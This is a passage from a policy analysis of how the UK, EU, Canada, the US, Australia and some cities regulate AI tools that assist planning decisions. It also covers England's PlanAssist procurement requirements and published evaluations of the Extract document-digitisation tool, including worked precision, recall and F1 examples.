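The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools for a public register. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out who must use it. According to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), the requirement applies to tools that have a significant influence on a decision, so it can cover a tool that assists a human decision-maker. The standard is better suited to planning than data protection law is in this respect.

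The requirement does not extend to English local government, as the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* notes. This is a weakness because councils take most planning decisions. The housing ministry should have to publish a record for a tool it runs, but a council does not have to publish one for a tool it buys. Councils can publish records voluntarily, and Camden, which is testing PlanAssist, has done so for a tool that finds tenants falling behind with their rent. The register listed only 59 systems when the Open Government Partnership wrote its story. Some information is deliberately withheld because a full description could expose trade secrets or help an attacker.

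A private member's bill from the House of Lords would have gone further by requiring public authorities to publish a risk assessment before using a system, log the system's operation automatically and keep a public register of the decisions it helped make. Shoosmiths judged that the bill was unlikely to progress without government support.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by their use and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Providers must build these systems to log events automatically. The design must also let people understand the output, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking), and override or stop the system. A deployer (an organisation that uses the system) must assign trained people to oversee it and must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The deployer must also tell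 people when the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. People significantly affected by such a decision can ask what part the system played.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Six days earlier, an amending law took effect, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It postponed the start for those uses to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations not to read the delay as a general pause in AI regulation. The delay probably changes little for planning offices, because Annex III does not list land-use planning.

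Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The entry on essential public services concerns people's eligibility for things like healthcare and public assistance. It is a poor match for an application to enlarge a kitchen, though a lawyer could try to argue that planning falls under it. The infrastructure entry covers safety components used in running roads or power networks, rather than permission to build them. The justice entry is closer because it includes tools that help judicial authorities research and apply the law. Software that helps an administrative court decide a planning challenge could therefore be high-risk even if the software that drafted the original refusal was not. The Commission can add uses within the listed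 areas by itself, but adding a new area would require legislation.

Even a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk rules if the tool performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people. Most planning assistants in the EU will therefore be subject to lighter duties. Under one of these, public bodies must disclose when AI wrote a text published to inform people about matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it, and a planning authority would usually say that both conditions were met.

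### Canada

Canada's federal *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, issued by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, applies to technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says this includes a system that summarises a client's information for an officer or recommends an approval, even if the officer makes the final decision. The directive does not cover checking that an applicant has filled in the mandatory fields, or research that affects no real client, but it does cover pilots on live cases. Under these definitions, the directive would have covered the tests of PlanAssist on live applications from the first day.

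Before launching an automated decision system, a Canadian federal department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The assessment asks 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 75. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a score of up to 25% of the risk points puts a system at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III and anything higher at Level IV. The system may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

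A department with 90 risk points has 53% of the maximum, which is Level III and requires a human decision. If it also earns at least 60 points for precautions, the assessment takes 15% off its risk score, leaving 76.5 points, or 45%. That is Level II, where the requirement no longer applies. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know the answer to a question, so a department that knows less about its risks can get a lower risk score.

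Other parts of the directive would suit planning well. A department that buys proprietary software must receive every released version and keep the right to test the software for an audit or court case. It can also authorise outsiders to do the testing. The department must document the system's decisions and keep the data traceable. However, the directive binds only about 97 federal institutions, and provinces and municipalities control most land use. It probably applies to a building permit from Parks Canada in a national park but not to one from the city of Toronto.

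### The United States and Australia

In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, created a single category of "high-impact" AI. *OMB Issues New Guidance* (ML Strategies, 2025) lists decisions about civil rights, housing and safety among those the category covers. *Accelerating Federal AI* (Jordan, 2025) reports that AI falls into the category only if its output is a "principal basis" for the decision.

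According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, federal agencies had 365 days to document that their high-impact systems met minimum practices, including testing before launch, monitoring and human oversight. They must also publicly disclose any waivers. If an agency cannot reduce the risks properly, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires it to stop using the system.

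The words "principal basis" are open to wide interpretation. PermitAI, the Department of Energy's tool for environmental reviews, gives staff material for a document that others then consider. An agency could reasonably say that the evidence and its officials' judgement were the principal basis, even if the tool had determined which past reviews anyone read.

A later memorandum, M-26-04, sets rules for buying language models. Contracts must require "truth-seeking" and ideological neutrality, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, according to Fiddler AI's *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI*. An agency might use the truth-seeking term against a supplier whose model invents citations, but the term does not create a duty to keep a record of each draft. Neither memorandum binds the cities and counties that handle most American building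 and zoning permits.

Australia's federal policy puts more emphasis on named individuals. Under version 2.0 of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, dated December 2025, agencies must name senior officials who are accountable for applying the policy and an owner for each use of AI within its scope (APS Academy, *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*). They must also keep an internal register of those uses and assess their risks, according to ACS (2025), Australia's membership body for computing professionals. The assessment form has fields for a reference number, the lead agency, the officer who completed it and the accountable owner (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025).

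All this would help an auditor find somebody to question, but it would help a homeowner less, because the register is internal and the public document is a general statement of how the agency uses AI. The policy also applies only at the federal level, while states and local councils decide most Australian planning applications.

### City registers

City laws have the advantage of covering the offices that issue permits. New York's Local Law 35 of 2022 requires city agencies to report each year on algorithmic tools that make or help make decisions that materially affect the public. Agencies must describe each tool's purpose, the kinds of data it analyses and any vendor's role. A 2024 San Francisco ordinance, now Chapter 22J of the Administrative Code, requires the city's chief information officer to publish an inventory of the AI that departments use.

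Both cover city planning departments, and New York's definition mostly avoids the question of who made the final decision. But neither requires the agency to keep the draft it received in a particular case. An applicant in either city could learn that the planning department has a drafting tool, but not what text the tool generated about their house.

### The rules side by side

The table shows the position in December 2026.

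| Rule | What triggers it | What the agency must record | What a person must do | What it publishes | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English planning law | Any planning decision | Reasons for refusals and for officers' grants | Decide, after weighing the material considerations | The decision and usually the officer's report | Courts; inspectors reconsider refusals on appeal |
| UK data protection, Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision about a person with no meaningful human involvement | How any human took part, under the ICO's draft guidance | Intervene if the person affected asks | Nothing routinely, but it must inform the person affected | The ICO and the courts |
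| UK transparency standard (ATRS) | A central government tool that significantly influences decisions or deals directly with the public | A description of the tool, its use and its risks | Complete the record; it sets no rule for individual cases | The record | Central government, as a matter of policy |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules from December 2027 | A use listed in Annex III, which omits land-use planning | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Oversee the system and override or stop it when necessary | An entry in an EU database, with some exceptions | National authorities |
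| Canada's directive | A federal system that makes or assists an administrative decision | An impact assessment and the system's decisions | Make the final decision at Levels III and IV | The impact assessment | The Treasury Board |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal AI that is a principal basis for a high-impact decision | Testing, monitoring and compliance with the minimum practices | Oversee the system | Any waivers, and an inventory of AI uses | OMB and the agency itself |
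| Australian policy, version 2.0 | A federal agency's AI use within the policy's scope | An internal register entry and a risk assessment | Take named responsibility for the use | A general transparency statement | The agency's accountable official, with the Digital Transformation Agency |
| New York Local Law 35 | A city tool that makes or assists decisions materially affecting the public | Its purpose, data and vendor | Report the tool; it sets no rule for individual cases | A yearly list | The city administration |
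| San Francisco Chapter 22J | A city department's use of AI | Details for the city's inventory | Report the system; it sets no rule for individual cases | The inventory | The chief information officer |

### When the tool only assists

Suppose a model drafts a refusal of the couple's extension, and an officer reads it, changes a sentence and signs it. In Barnet, the safeguards for automated decisions would apply only if the officer's involvement was not meaningful, and the council would make the first judgment on that. The tool would have to be on the national register only if a central government body was responsible for it. In Lyon or Munich, the AI Act's high-risk rules would not apply even after December 2027. A US federal agency would ask whether the draft was a principal basis for the decision. Only the Canadian directive and the two cities' laws would clearly cover the tool, but they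 do not apply to planning decisions in Barnet.

Organisations often misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions", according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that many of them had described the software as decision support. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also found that organisations apply the concept of meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The finding may not fully apply to planning, because recruiters screen far more people per vacancy than a planning officer has cases. Still, councils have the same incentive to describe a tool as decision support,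 because the label spares them work.

In 2023 the European Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision when the lender drew heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an AI recommendation that planning officers nearly always follow could itself be an automated decision. This would matter most in the EU, where the older and stricter version of Article 22 still applies. In 2025, however, an Austrian court accepted that a system used by employment advisers was not solely automated. Shoosmiths lists the controls that persuaded the court, all of which a planning office could adopt. They include training in independent assessment, routine scrutiny of results, record keeping and a right to independent review.

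There are good reasons to have a boundary. Word processors, mapping systems and search engines all influence planning reports, and a rule that covered every form of assistance would make small planning teams spend too much time assessing trivial tools. If the official tool required too much compliance work, some officers would paste the application into an ordinary chatbot instead, and nobody would have a record of it. An assisted decision also has protections that a fully automated one lacks, because an identifiable officer must weigh the considerations, give reasons and answer for them. The government's voluntary AI Playbook relies on that distinction in its guidance that services affecting people's legal rights should use AI only to support a human decision-maker.

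The case against distinguishing automated from assisted decisions is that the distinction depends on what the officer did with the draft, which the rules mostly fail to capture. The protections of an assisted decision exist only if the officer used them, and a signature does not show that. Councils also have an incentive to involve a person just enough to satisfy the definition, because adding a reviewer takes a decision out of the regime for automated decisions. The most important drafting mistakes, such as omitting a policy that the search never retrieved, happen before the reviewer starts work. A right to human intervention would not help much with those mistakes, because a person has already reviewed the decision.

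On balance, the Canadian approach is better. Its test is whether the output reaches the person deciding a case, which anyone can check from the software's design, and its duties vary with the likely harm. It exempts clerical checks, so it need not overwhelm a small office. Its scoring does need repair. For householder applications, the duties could be light: a public entry for the tool, a saved copy of each draft and its sources, and a line in the officer's report saying that AI helped write it. The main objection is cost, which is modest when a central ministry builds one tool for many councils but more serious for a small authority that buys its own.

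English ministers could close part of the gap without a new Act. Under Article 22D, they can declare that a given kind of review does not count as meaningful involvement, which would extend the safeguards to decisions that officers approve with little scrutiny. They could also use this power to declare that an officer's signature is enough to count as meaningful involvement.

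## What did England's government demand of its AI planning assistant?

Even where legislation doesn't regulate an assistive tool, a government that buys one can write rules for it into the contract. England's government did this when it bought PlanAssist, previously called Augmented Planning Decisions, and it published its requirements before it chose a supplier. The main document is the December 2025 invitation to tender, *Augmented Planning Decisions (APD) Solution Procurement*, by DSIT's interim procurement lead (Hall, 2025). It set out what bidders had to build, how officials would mark their bids and which promises would become part of the contract.

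### From 35 suppliers to one

Thirty-five suppliers answered a first questionnaire, in which DSIT gave the most weight, 40%, to skill with frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Officials invited five of them to bid. Each had to build a working prototype, unpaid, between 18 December and 12 January, demonstrate it on 13 or 14 January, and submit a written bid by Thursday 15 January. Officials planned to announce the winner the following Monday, which left them two working days to mark the written bids. Each bidder had to give 33 answers on the functional requirements alone, making 165 in all. Google Cloud won the contract, with Google DeepMind and Faculty as its partners.

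The invitation contains mistakes that suggest haste. It gives three different deadlines for bids. One part of the live demonstration covers the use of local policies and constraints such as conservation areas. The invitation's descriptions of excellent and adequate performance for that part are identical, so assessors had no stated basis for telling them apart.

DSIT estimated the contract at £10 million including VAT, over up to 39 months. The first phase was a three-month "alpha" with two councils, although three (Barnet, Camden and Dorset) were testing the tool by May 2026. In the second phase, the supplier would test it in at least 12 councils that together handle 50,000 applications a year. The supplier would then extend the tool to the other 305 planning authorities in England by April 2028 and support it for a further year. The government had sole discretion over whether to proceed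 with each phase after the first.

The housing ministry can also end the contract at the close of any phase on 30 days' notice. Hall told bidders why it might do so: the benefits may not justify the cost, councils may lose interest, the ministry's technical staff may judge the product unready, or ministers or Parliament may withhold approval or money. This right is probably the government's strongest protection, because a supplier that disappoints in a small pilot could lose the national roll-out. But none of these reasons is specifically about audit or consistency, so the right helps secure them only if the people who judge readiness think to check for them.

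### What the prototypes had to show

The demonstration carried 40 of the 100 marks. Officials gave each bidder 60 past planning cases with known outcomes. The bidder had to run at least ten through its prototype and report how many the prototype finished, how many it decided and justified correctly, and how many it wrongly approved, which Hall classed as critical errors. Officials then chose three more cases for the prototype to handle live. Planning authorities had already decided these but had not yet published the results, so no model could have learned the answers in training or found them on the web.

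The test was well designed but very small. If nine in ten of the cases were approvals, as among householder applications generally, a random sample of ten would contain no refusals about 35% of the time, and a random sample of three about 73% of the time. On a sample with no refusals, a program that approves everything would be right every time. Officials may have deliberately included more refusals, which would have been wise.

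Officials marked the demonstration on 37 criteria. They scored each from 0 to 3, then counted a 3 as 4 to separate the strongest bidders. The maximum of 148 points was scaled to 40 marks, so a top score on one criterion was worth 1.08 marks. Ten criteria concerned explanation. Bidders had to show, in prepared examples and again live, that their prototype gave policy citations an officer could open and set out its reasoning from policy to conclusion. The prototype also had to point out uncertainty, missing information and conflicts between policies. These ten criteria were worth up to 10.8 marks, so a bidder whose prototype gave poor reasons would have struggled to win.

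The criteria on errors were less strict. A bidder could earn the top score on wrongful approvals among the prepared cases by counting them accurately, analysing their causes thoroughly and planning how to reduce them, with targets. There was no maximum number of errors, so a prototype that wrongly approved three schemes out of ten could in principle earn full marks on this criterion if its makers explained the failures well. One of the live criteria mentioned "a high success rate" but gave no figure. Rewarding candour makes some sense after less than four weeks' work, when ten results reveal little about the finished product. But the finished product needs a limit on errors, and the written requirements on accuracy did not set one.

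The requirements did include a duty to report and improve the tool's F1 score (D1.26), which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the tool's positive results that are right, and recall is the share of the real positives that it finds. The score is high only if both are high. But it depends on whether a "positive" means an approval or a refusal, which D1.26 does not specify.

The choice of positive result matters a great deal when most applications succeed. The two assistants described earlier matched the council equally often, although the first caught only four of the 20 refusals and the second caught 16. They score 0.957 and 0.955 if approval is the positive result, so the laxer tool scores slightly higher, but 0.33 and 0.67 if refusal is. Hall seems to have treated false approvals as the false positives, which implies that approval was the positive result, and this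 would make the difference between the two tools hard to see.

### Reasons and records

The 33 functional requirements (D1.01 to D1.33) describe what the software must do. Eight matter most for checking a decision. Officials gave half marks for an answer they judged "adequate", and their descriptions of an adequate answer show how much they would tolerate when choosing a supplier.

| Requirement | What the supplier must provide | What could still earn half marks |
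|---|---|---|
| D1.09, explanation | Reasoning behind each recommendation that officers can read | A workable approach with some doubt about its format or how it fits into the software |
| D1.12, citations | Citations that officers can verify for factual claims | Citations for most factual claims |
| D1.28, audit trail | A log nobody can alter, from receipt to final decision, with times, system versions and models | A log of most key events, perhaps with incomplete details of versions and models |
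| D1.29, recorded reasons | Input data, policy references, chain of logic and confidence scores, in a structured form that non-experts can follow | A record in which the chain of logic may be incomplete |
| D1.30, data access | A report within 30 days on the data used, its influence on the decision, the logic and the consequences | A report that may take manual work and explain the data's influence only thinly |
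| D1.31, escalation | A way to pass on cases with low confidence or conflicting policies for attention | Detection that may be inconsistent or need manual checks |
| D1.32, final decision | An officer's signature before publication, no decisions by the software alone, and a record that the officer reviewed the supporting information | Software that generally cannot issue decisions alone, though exceptions may exist |
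| D1.33, overrides | A way to choose another conclusion and record why, with a running override rate that helps to improve the system | A record of overrides that the supplier does not use systematically |

If the supplier meets these requirements in full, a council will have a much better record than it has of most decisions today. For example, PlanAssist might recommend refusing the couple's extension, cite the policy on rear extensions and give its recommendation a low confidence score. The software would flag the case, and the officer might approve the extension because the neighbour's garden is higher, record that reason and sign. A year later, an auditor could find out which version of which model wrote the draft, what it recommended and why the officer disagreed.

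Data protection law entitles people to an account of the logic behind a decision only when the decision was solely automated. The ministry went further in D1.30, which requires PlanAssist to be able to produce such an account for decisions that an officer signs. A council that wanted to share the account could no longer say its software couldn't produce one, though D1.30 doesn't give the couple a right to see it.

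Another requirement, D1.05, addresses the legal duty to explain a departure from earlier decisions. The tool must search past decisions for relevant precedents and use them in its recommendation, but the ministry did not set a test for whether it finds the right ones.

The requirements for confidence scores are weaker. A score of 90% is useful only if the tool is right in about 90% of the cases that receive it. Neither D1.29 nor D1.31 requires the supplier to show this, or sets the score below which the software escalates a case. A tool that gave a high score to a wrong assessment of a harmful extension would comply with both requirements without escalating the case.

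The requirement for an officer's signature is also hard to reconcile with DSIT's long-term vision, which it described to bidders as "near-instant decisions for straightforward applications". Under D1.32, an officer must sign every decision, and the record must show that the officer reviewed the supporting information. The software can draft almost instantly if the officer then has as long as the case needs, but a council that expects the decision itself to be almost instant can't meet the requirement, because nobody can review drawings and objections in a few seconds.

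A smaller conflict concerns learning from officers. Under D1.33 the supplier must use officers' overrides to improve the system, but a non-functional requirement (the category covering matters such as security and reliability) forbids training on application data. An officer's reason for overriding a draft will usually refer to details of the application. The supplier could comply with both rules by rewriting the tool's instructions or correcting its policy store, without retraining the model on the cases.

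### How much these promises counted

Officials marked the functional requirements in the same way as the demonstration, so 33 top answers would earn 4 points each, or 132 in total. Hall gave two different rates for converting those points into marks. The summary table allots 9% of the total marks to the functional requirements, but the formula in the section about them uses 5%. A top answer on the audit trail was therefore worth 0.27 marks out of 100 (4 × 9 / 132) at the first rate, or 0.15 (4 × 5 / 132) at the second. The 9% figure seems more likely to be intended, because the table's quality marks add up to the stated 80% only with that figure.

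The six requirements from D1.28 to D1.33, which cover the log, recorded reasons, data access, escalation, signatures and overrides, were together worth 1.6 marks out of 100 at the higher rate and 0.9 at the lower. The government described a product that scored zero for D1.30 as "unsuitable for operational use", but the marking procedure for this part set no minimum score, so a zero would not in itself have eliminated the bid.

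Social value, which covers benefits such as apprenticeships and work for small firms, carried 10 marks, more than all 33 functional requirements together. That weighting follows a general policy for central government contracts, so it reveals little about this project. Question C6, in which the ministry asked how the supplier would make planning officers confident in the tool's decisions, reveals more. A top answer was worth 0.56 marks, about twice as much as a top answer on the audit trail, even at the higher rate. The description of a top answer to C6 mentions training, user support and continuing engagement, but not evidence that the tool is accurate, so a supplier could earn full marks without providing such evidence.

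The low weighting is defensible. Marks are meant to separate bidders, and five competent software companies would all promise to keep a log. Officials also learn more from watching a prototype work than from reading about an audit trail in 250 words, the limit for D1.28. But by that reasoning the log should have been part of the demonstration, and none of the 37 criteria required a log, an officer's signature or a count of overrides. The closest were two criteria on whether an officer could question a recommendation and feed corrections back.

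The government could have made the audit trail a condition of entry, as it did with other requirements, but a supplier that offered none could stay in the competition. Bidders had to return five documents, including a letter accepting the contract terms in full. At the questionnaire stage they also had to commit to eight general requirements, which covered data storage in the UK or another approved place, a cybersecurity certificate, secure design, data protection law, rules on smart data, two government technology standards and accessibility for disabled users. All of these were pass-or-fail, and none of the 33 functional requirements was among them. The commitment to data protection law overlaps only partly with D1.30.

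### What the contract adds

The requirements bind the winner even where they carried few marks. Hall stated that the functional requirements would go into Schedule 2 of the contract, the specification, and the winner's answers into Schedule 4. Google Cloud and its partners must therefore supply an unalterable log that includes model versions, however many marks their answer on it earned. They must also supply software that cannot issue a decision alone, even though an answer that allowed for exceptions could have earned half marks. This is a good answer to much of the criticism of the scoring, because a supplier that left out the log would be in breach of contract, which is far more serious than losing a quarter of a mark.

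The contract protects councils less well where its requirements are vague. D1.28 covers "everything" from receipt of the application onwards and ends its list of examples with "etc.". The ministry could argue that "everything" includes the passages the software retrieved and the instructions it gave to the model. The supplier could argue that it has logged every step and that the retrieved text is part of the software's internal workings. D1.27 requires the tool to "minimise false positives", but without an agreed figure it would be hard to prove that a supplier had failed to do so.

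Enforcement is mainly up to the ministry, which buys the service for the benefit of councils and other users. If Dorset found that its logs lacked the model version, it would probably have to persuade the ministry to act. The ministry would have a reason to listen, since it needs willing councils for the later phases, but it also has a national target for speed and may not share one council's priorities.

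Ownership affects what an auditor can examine later. The ministry will own most of what the supplier creates for the project, including the training data built from planning decisions, the processing steps and the algorithms that interpret planning policy. It will therefore not need a company's permission to inspect the rules the tool uses to interpret policy. The supplier keeps any changes to the underlying language models, but the ministry owns planning-specific fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on planning examples. Fine-tuning normally changes the model itself, so both sides could claim the result. An auditor who wanted to rerun a 2026 decision in 2029 might need the fine-tuned model as it was in 2026.

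### Must the same application get the same recommendation?

Nothing in the demonstration criteria or the business, functional and non-functional requirements obliges the tool to give the same wording, reasons or recommendation when an officer submits the same application twice. Bidders had to report on at least ten "runs", which the heading above those criteria describes as ten case studies. They compared each result with the known outcome, not with an earlier result for the same case. Some of the marking descriptions list consistency as a merit, but none includes a test for it.

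Two requirements partly address reproducibility. D1.28 requires the log to record the system version and the model. D2.14 requires the supplier to put new versions into use as defined releases, so that the ministry can track which models and datasets were in service. An auditor could therefore identify the version that produced a draft. Repeating a result requires knowing the version, but the same version may still produce a different draft the next time.

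Two further requirements make results harder to repeat. Under D2.02, PlanAssist must work with different language models so that the ministry can replace one with another. Under D2.04, it must have a second and a third model provider in reserve and switch to them automatically when the first fails or responds too slowly. One household's application might go to one company's model in the morning, and the identical extension next door to another company's model on a busy afternoon. Different models can produce different assessments of the same facts. The log should show which model handled each case, but D2.04 does not require the software to tell the officer, or require the reserve models to pass the same tests as the first.

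The ministry had good reasons to want interchangeable models. They avoid dependence on one company, which matters when a partner in the winning bid, Google DeepMind, develops language models itself. Providers also retire models, and the contract could last until 2029. Automatic switching is harder to justify. The non-functional requirements put great weight on keeping the service running. The tool must be available 99.5% of the time and able to process 5,000 applications a day, about four times what English councils receive on an average working day. But the law allows eight weeks for a householder decision, so an officer can usually wait an hour for the normal model to recover or continue by hand, which D2.07 requires the tool to allow when the AI is unavailable. It would be better to switch providers only after someone has tested the replacement on the same cases.

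A repeat test would have taken little extra work, because each bidder already had 60 cases with known outcomes. Officials could have asked for five runs of each case, 300 in all, and a count of the cases in which the recommendation changed. They could also have asked for the same count after a switch to the second provider. Such a test would fit naturally in the contract's schedules on testing and performance, and the ministry could make it a condition of paying for the next phase.

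### How the EU's model clauses differ

Public buyers elsewhere can base such terms on existing model clauses for AI contracts. In March 2025 a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published revised clauses, developed from terms that the city of Amsterdam had written for its suppliers. The clauses are voluntary, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. A planning authority could choose the full version even though the AI Act does not class its tool as high-risk.

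The full version of the clauses includes much of what the English requirements do, such as automatic logs and human oversight, but it also has the buyer and supplier write the expected levels of accuracy into an annex. They can still choose a poor measure or a low figure, but they must choose something, and the buyer can hold the supplier to it. A council using these clauses could insist, for example, that the tool catch at least 16 of 20 old refusals. Neither the clauses nor the English requirements call for identical answers to identical applications. Canada's federal directive is firmer than the English requirements on the buyer's access to the software for testing.

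The EU clauses also require the supplier to help the public body explain an individual result, which can include naming the main factors and the changes to the input that would have led to a different result. The couple might learn, for example, that the tool would have supported an extension 3.5 metres deep instead of 4.2. That is more helpful to them than a page of reasoning, and an officer can check it by entering the new depth and running the application again. But if the tool's recommendation varies between runs, a single changed answer may be due to chance rather than the depth, and the officer would have to run both versions several times to find out.

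## How well do the tools perform?

The PlanAssist contract doesn't specify a level of accuracy, so evidence of how well the tool works has to come from trials. The first published result measures time rather than accuracy.

### The 58% cut in assessment time

Barnet, Camden and Dorset volunteered for the first trial, the alpha, which began in May 2026. MHCLG Digital said the ministry wanted to test how robust the prototype was in places with different planning environments and computer systems. Larter and Thacker reported at the end of October that the prototype had cut the time taken to assess householder applications by "up to 58%".

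Other accounts leave out the words "up to". *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (2026), a review of the announcement by the architecture practice Urbanist Architecture, reports that the government described a 58% cut in the time spent on key planning tasks, while Google described a cut in the average officer time spent on householder assessment tasks. These descriptions don't make clear whether 58% is the average saving or the maximum. If Barnet had saved 58%, Camden 40% and Dorset 25%, "up to 58%" would be accurate, but the average across the three councils would be 41%. None of the descriptions gives the number of cases or officers behind the figure.

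The 58% cut also applies only to assessment tasks, such as finding policies and drafting the report. Suppose an officer spends five hours on the couple's extension, three on these tasks and two on the site visit, phone calls and emails. The cut would save about an hour and three quarters, or 35% of the officer's time on the case.

*Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning* (Larter and Thacker, June 2026) says that officers review every line the tool generates and can edit its reasoning. The 58% time saving is real only if it accounts for the time this takes. Urbanist Architecture makes the same point about corrections and any work that moves elsewhere in the process.

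Applicants care about how long they wait. The 58% saving is in officers' working time, so it doesn't cut the eight weeks to 3.4 or meet the government's four-week target. Three of the eight weeks go on consultation, and for much of the rest the file sits in a queue while the officer deals with other cases. Saving two hours of work on one application brings its decision forward by two hours at most. The couple would gain weeks only if officers used the hours saved across many cases to clear the householder queue. The government has also promised those hours to larger housing schemes, which would leave fewer for householder applications.

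None of these accounts includes a measure of decision quality, such as how often officers rejected the tool's recommendation or how often they should have. This also weakens the time figure, since timing alone can't show whether officers work 58% faster because the drafts are good or because they check them less carefully than they would check their own work. MHCLG Digital reported that early testers saw PlanAssist as a way to make their jobs more satisfying as well as quicker, but those testers were volunteers in the first weeks of the trial.

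The ministry was satisfied enough to expand the trial. In June it had planned to add nine councils, and in October it added 12: Ashford, Bristol, Cumberland, Lambeth, Newcastle, North Lincolnshire, Nottingham, Redbridge, Rochdale, South Gloucestershire, Stoke-on-Trent and Westminster. They join in three groups during a 12-month "beta" on live applications. The geographic spread is much better than the alpha's because it includes councils in the North and the Midlands.

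### Extract against records made by hand

The evidence on Extract, which turns old planning documents into data, is far more detailed. The Incubator for AI, the government team that built it, published *Extract evaluation* when the tool opened to all councils in June 2026. The team ran Extract on 413 documents for which councils already had digital records, and compared its output with those records. For each of the three document types, the team took documents from ten local authorities, chosen to represent different regions and both urban and rural areas.

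| Document type | Documents tested | What counted as good | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation area | 211 | The boundary overlaps the hand-drawn one by at least 80% | 81–89% |
| Article 4 direction | 80 | The boundary overlaps the hand-drawn one by at least 80% | 40–58% |
| Article 4 direction | 80, though many records lacked this field | The list of building rights affected is at least 80% correct | 69–88% |
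| Tree preservation order | 122 | The record includes every tree and group of trees | 90–97% |
| Tree preservation order | 122 | At least 80% of trees and groups are close to the right place | 58–72% |

The ranges are 90% confidence intervals. Overlap means the area inside both boundaries divided by the area inside either. If Extract draws a square of the right size but shifts it sideways by a tenth of its width, the overlap is 90/110, or 82%, and the result passes. On a conservation area 200 metres wide, that is an error of 20 metres, enough to put a house at the edge on the wrong side of the line. The team's threshold identifies drafts that need only minor edits, and the team concluded that Extract is not suitable as an automated solution.

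Extract's worst result in the table is also the most important for house extensions. It maps the areas covered by Article 4 directions well only about half the time, and these directions can remove a homeowner's right to build without applying for planning permission. The documents tend to be old, and many cover open land without the landmarks that the software uses to position a map. Extract also performs poorly on maps of a single property and maps that print no road names. One of the failures in user testing was a tree preservation order from Stoke-on-Trent whose map showed little more than a bowling club. At the launch, a Stoke planning officer told MHCLG Digital that the data the council asked Extract for was "100% accurate", though from a small sample. These accounts can both be true, but results from 413 documents are better evidence than one council's experience.

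Extract correctly recorded the date a council made a tree preservation order in 93% of cases, against 66% for the existing hand-made records, mainly because people had often left the field empty. When a document had no date, Extract occasionally picked a wrong one from elsewhere in the text, but the team never saw it invent one. The hand-made records are therefore an imperfect standard for checking Extract's output. In a few cases Extract seemed to have added trees to an order, but these trees had since been felled or removed from the order.

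The time savings are less certain than the accuracy. The team watched a small number of users and estimated that a good draft cuts the work by 60% to 80%. It had no timings for poor drafts, so it cautiously assumed they save no time. If about two thirds of drafts are good and each saves around three quarters of the time, the overall saving is about half. The team's fuller model gave 40% to 55%. The team reported low confidence in these estimates. The test also used documents that councils had already digitised, and the undigitised documents the tool is meant for may be harder.

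Publicity for Extract has been less careful. An early government press release, *Experimental AI could help councils meet housing targets by digitising records*, compared 40 seconds for the tool with one to two hours for a planner. That implies a saving of about 99%, because it leaves out the time a person needs to check and correct the draft. The evaluation later estimated that a typical authority with about 600 documents would need 260 hours to digitise them all with Extract and 515 hours without it, a saving of 255 hours. In their June article, Larter and Thacker reported this as 255 hours "a year", but a council digitises its old documents only once, so most of the saving will not recur.

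### Precision, recall and F1

The Incubator required the tool to score at least 80% on both precision (the share of the rights it lists that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct rights that it lists) when listing the building rights in an Article 4 direction.

Suppose a direction removes five rights, and Extract ticks four boxes on the form. Three of the four ticks are correct, so precision is 3/4, or 0.75. Extract has found three of the five rights, so recall is 3/5, or 0.60, and it fails the Incubator's test on both measures.

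The F1 score combines the two into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or 0.67. The formula is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a tool can't get a good score by ticking everything. If the form lists 20 rights, of which 5 are correct, and Extract ticks all 20, recall is 1 but precision is only 5/20, or 0.25. The ordinary average of the two would be 0.63, while F1 is 0.40.

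F1 gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, but in planning one is often more serious than the other. If Extract wrongly lists a right as removed, a homeowner may apply for permission unnecessarily and lose some weeks and a fee. If it misses a removed right, a homeowner may build something unlawful. The F1 score doesn't show which mistake a tool tends to make, so a council should ask for precision and recall separately.

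### Consultation responses

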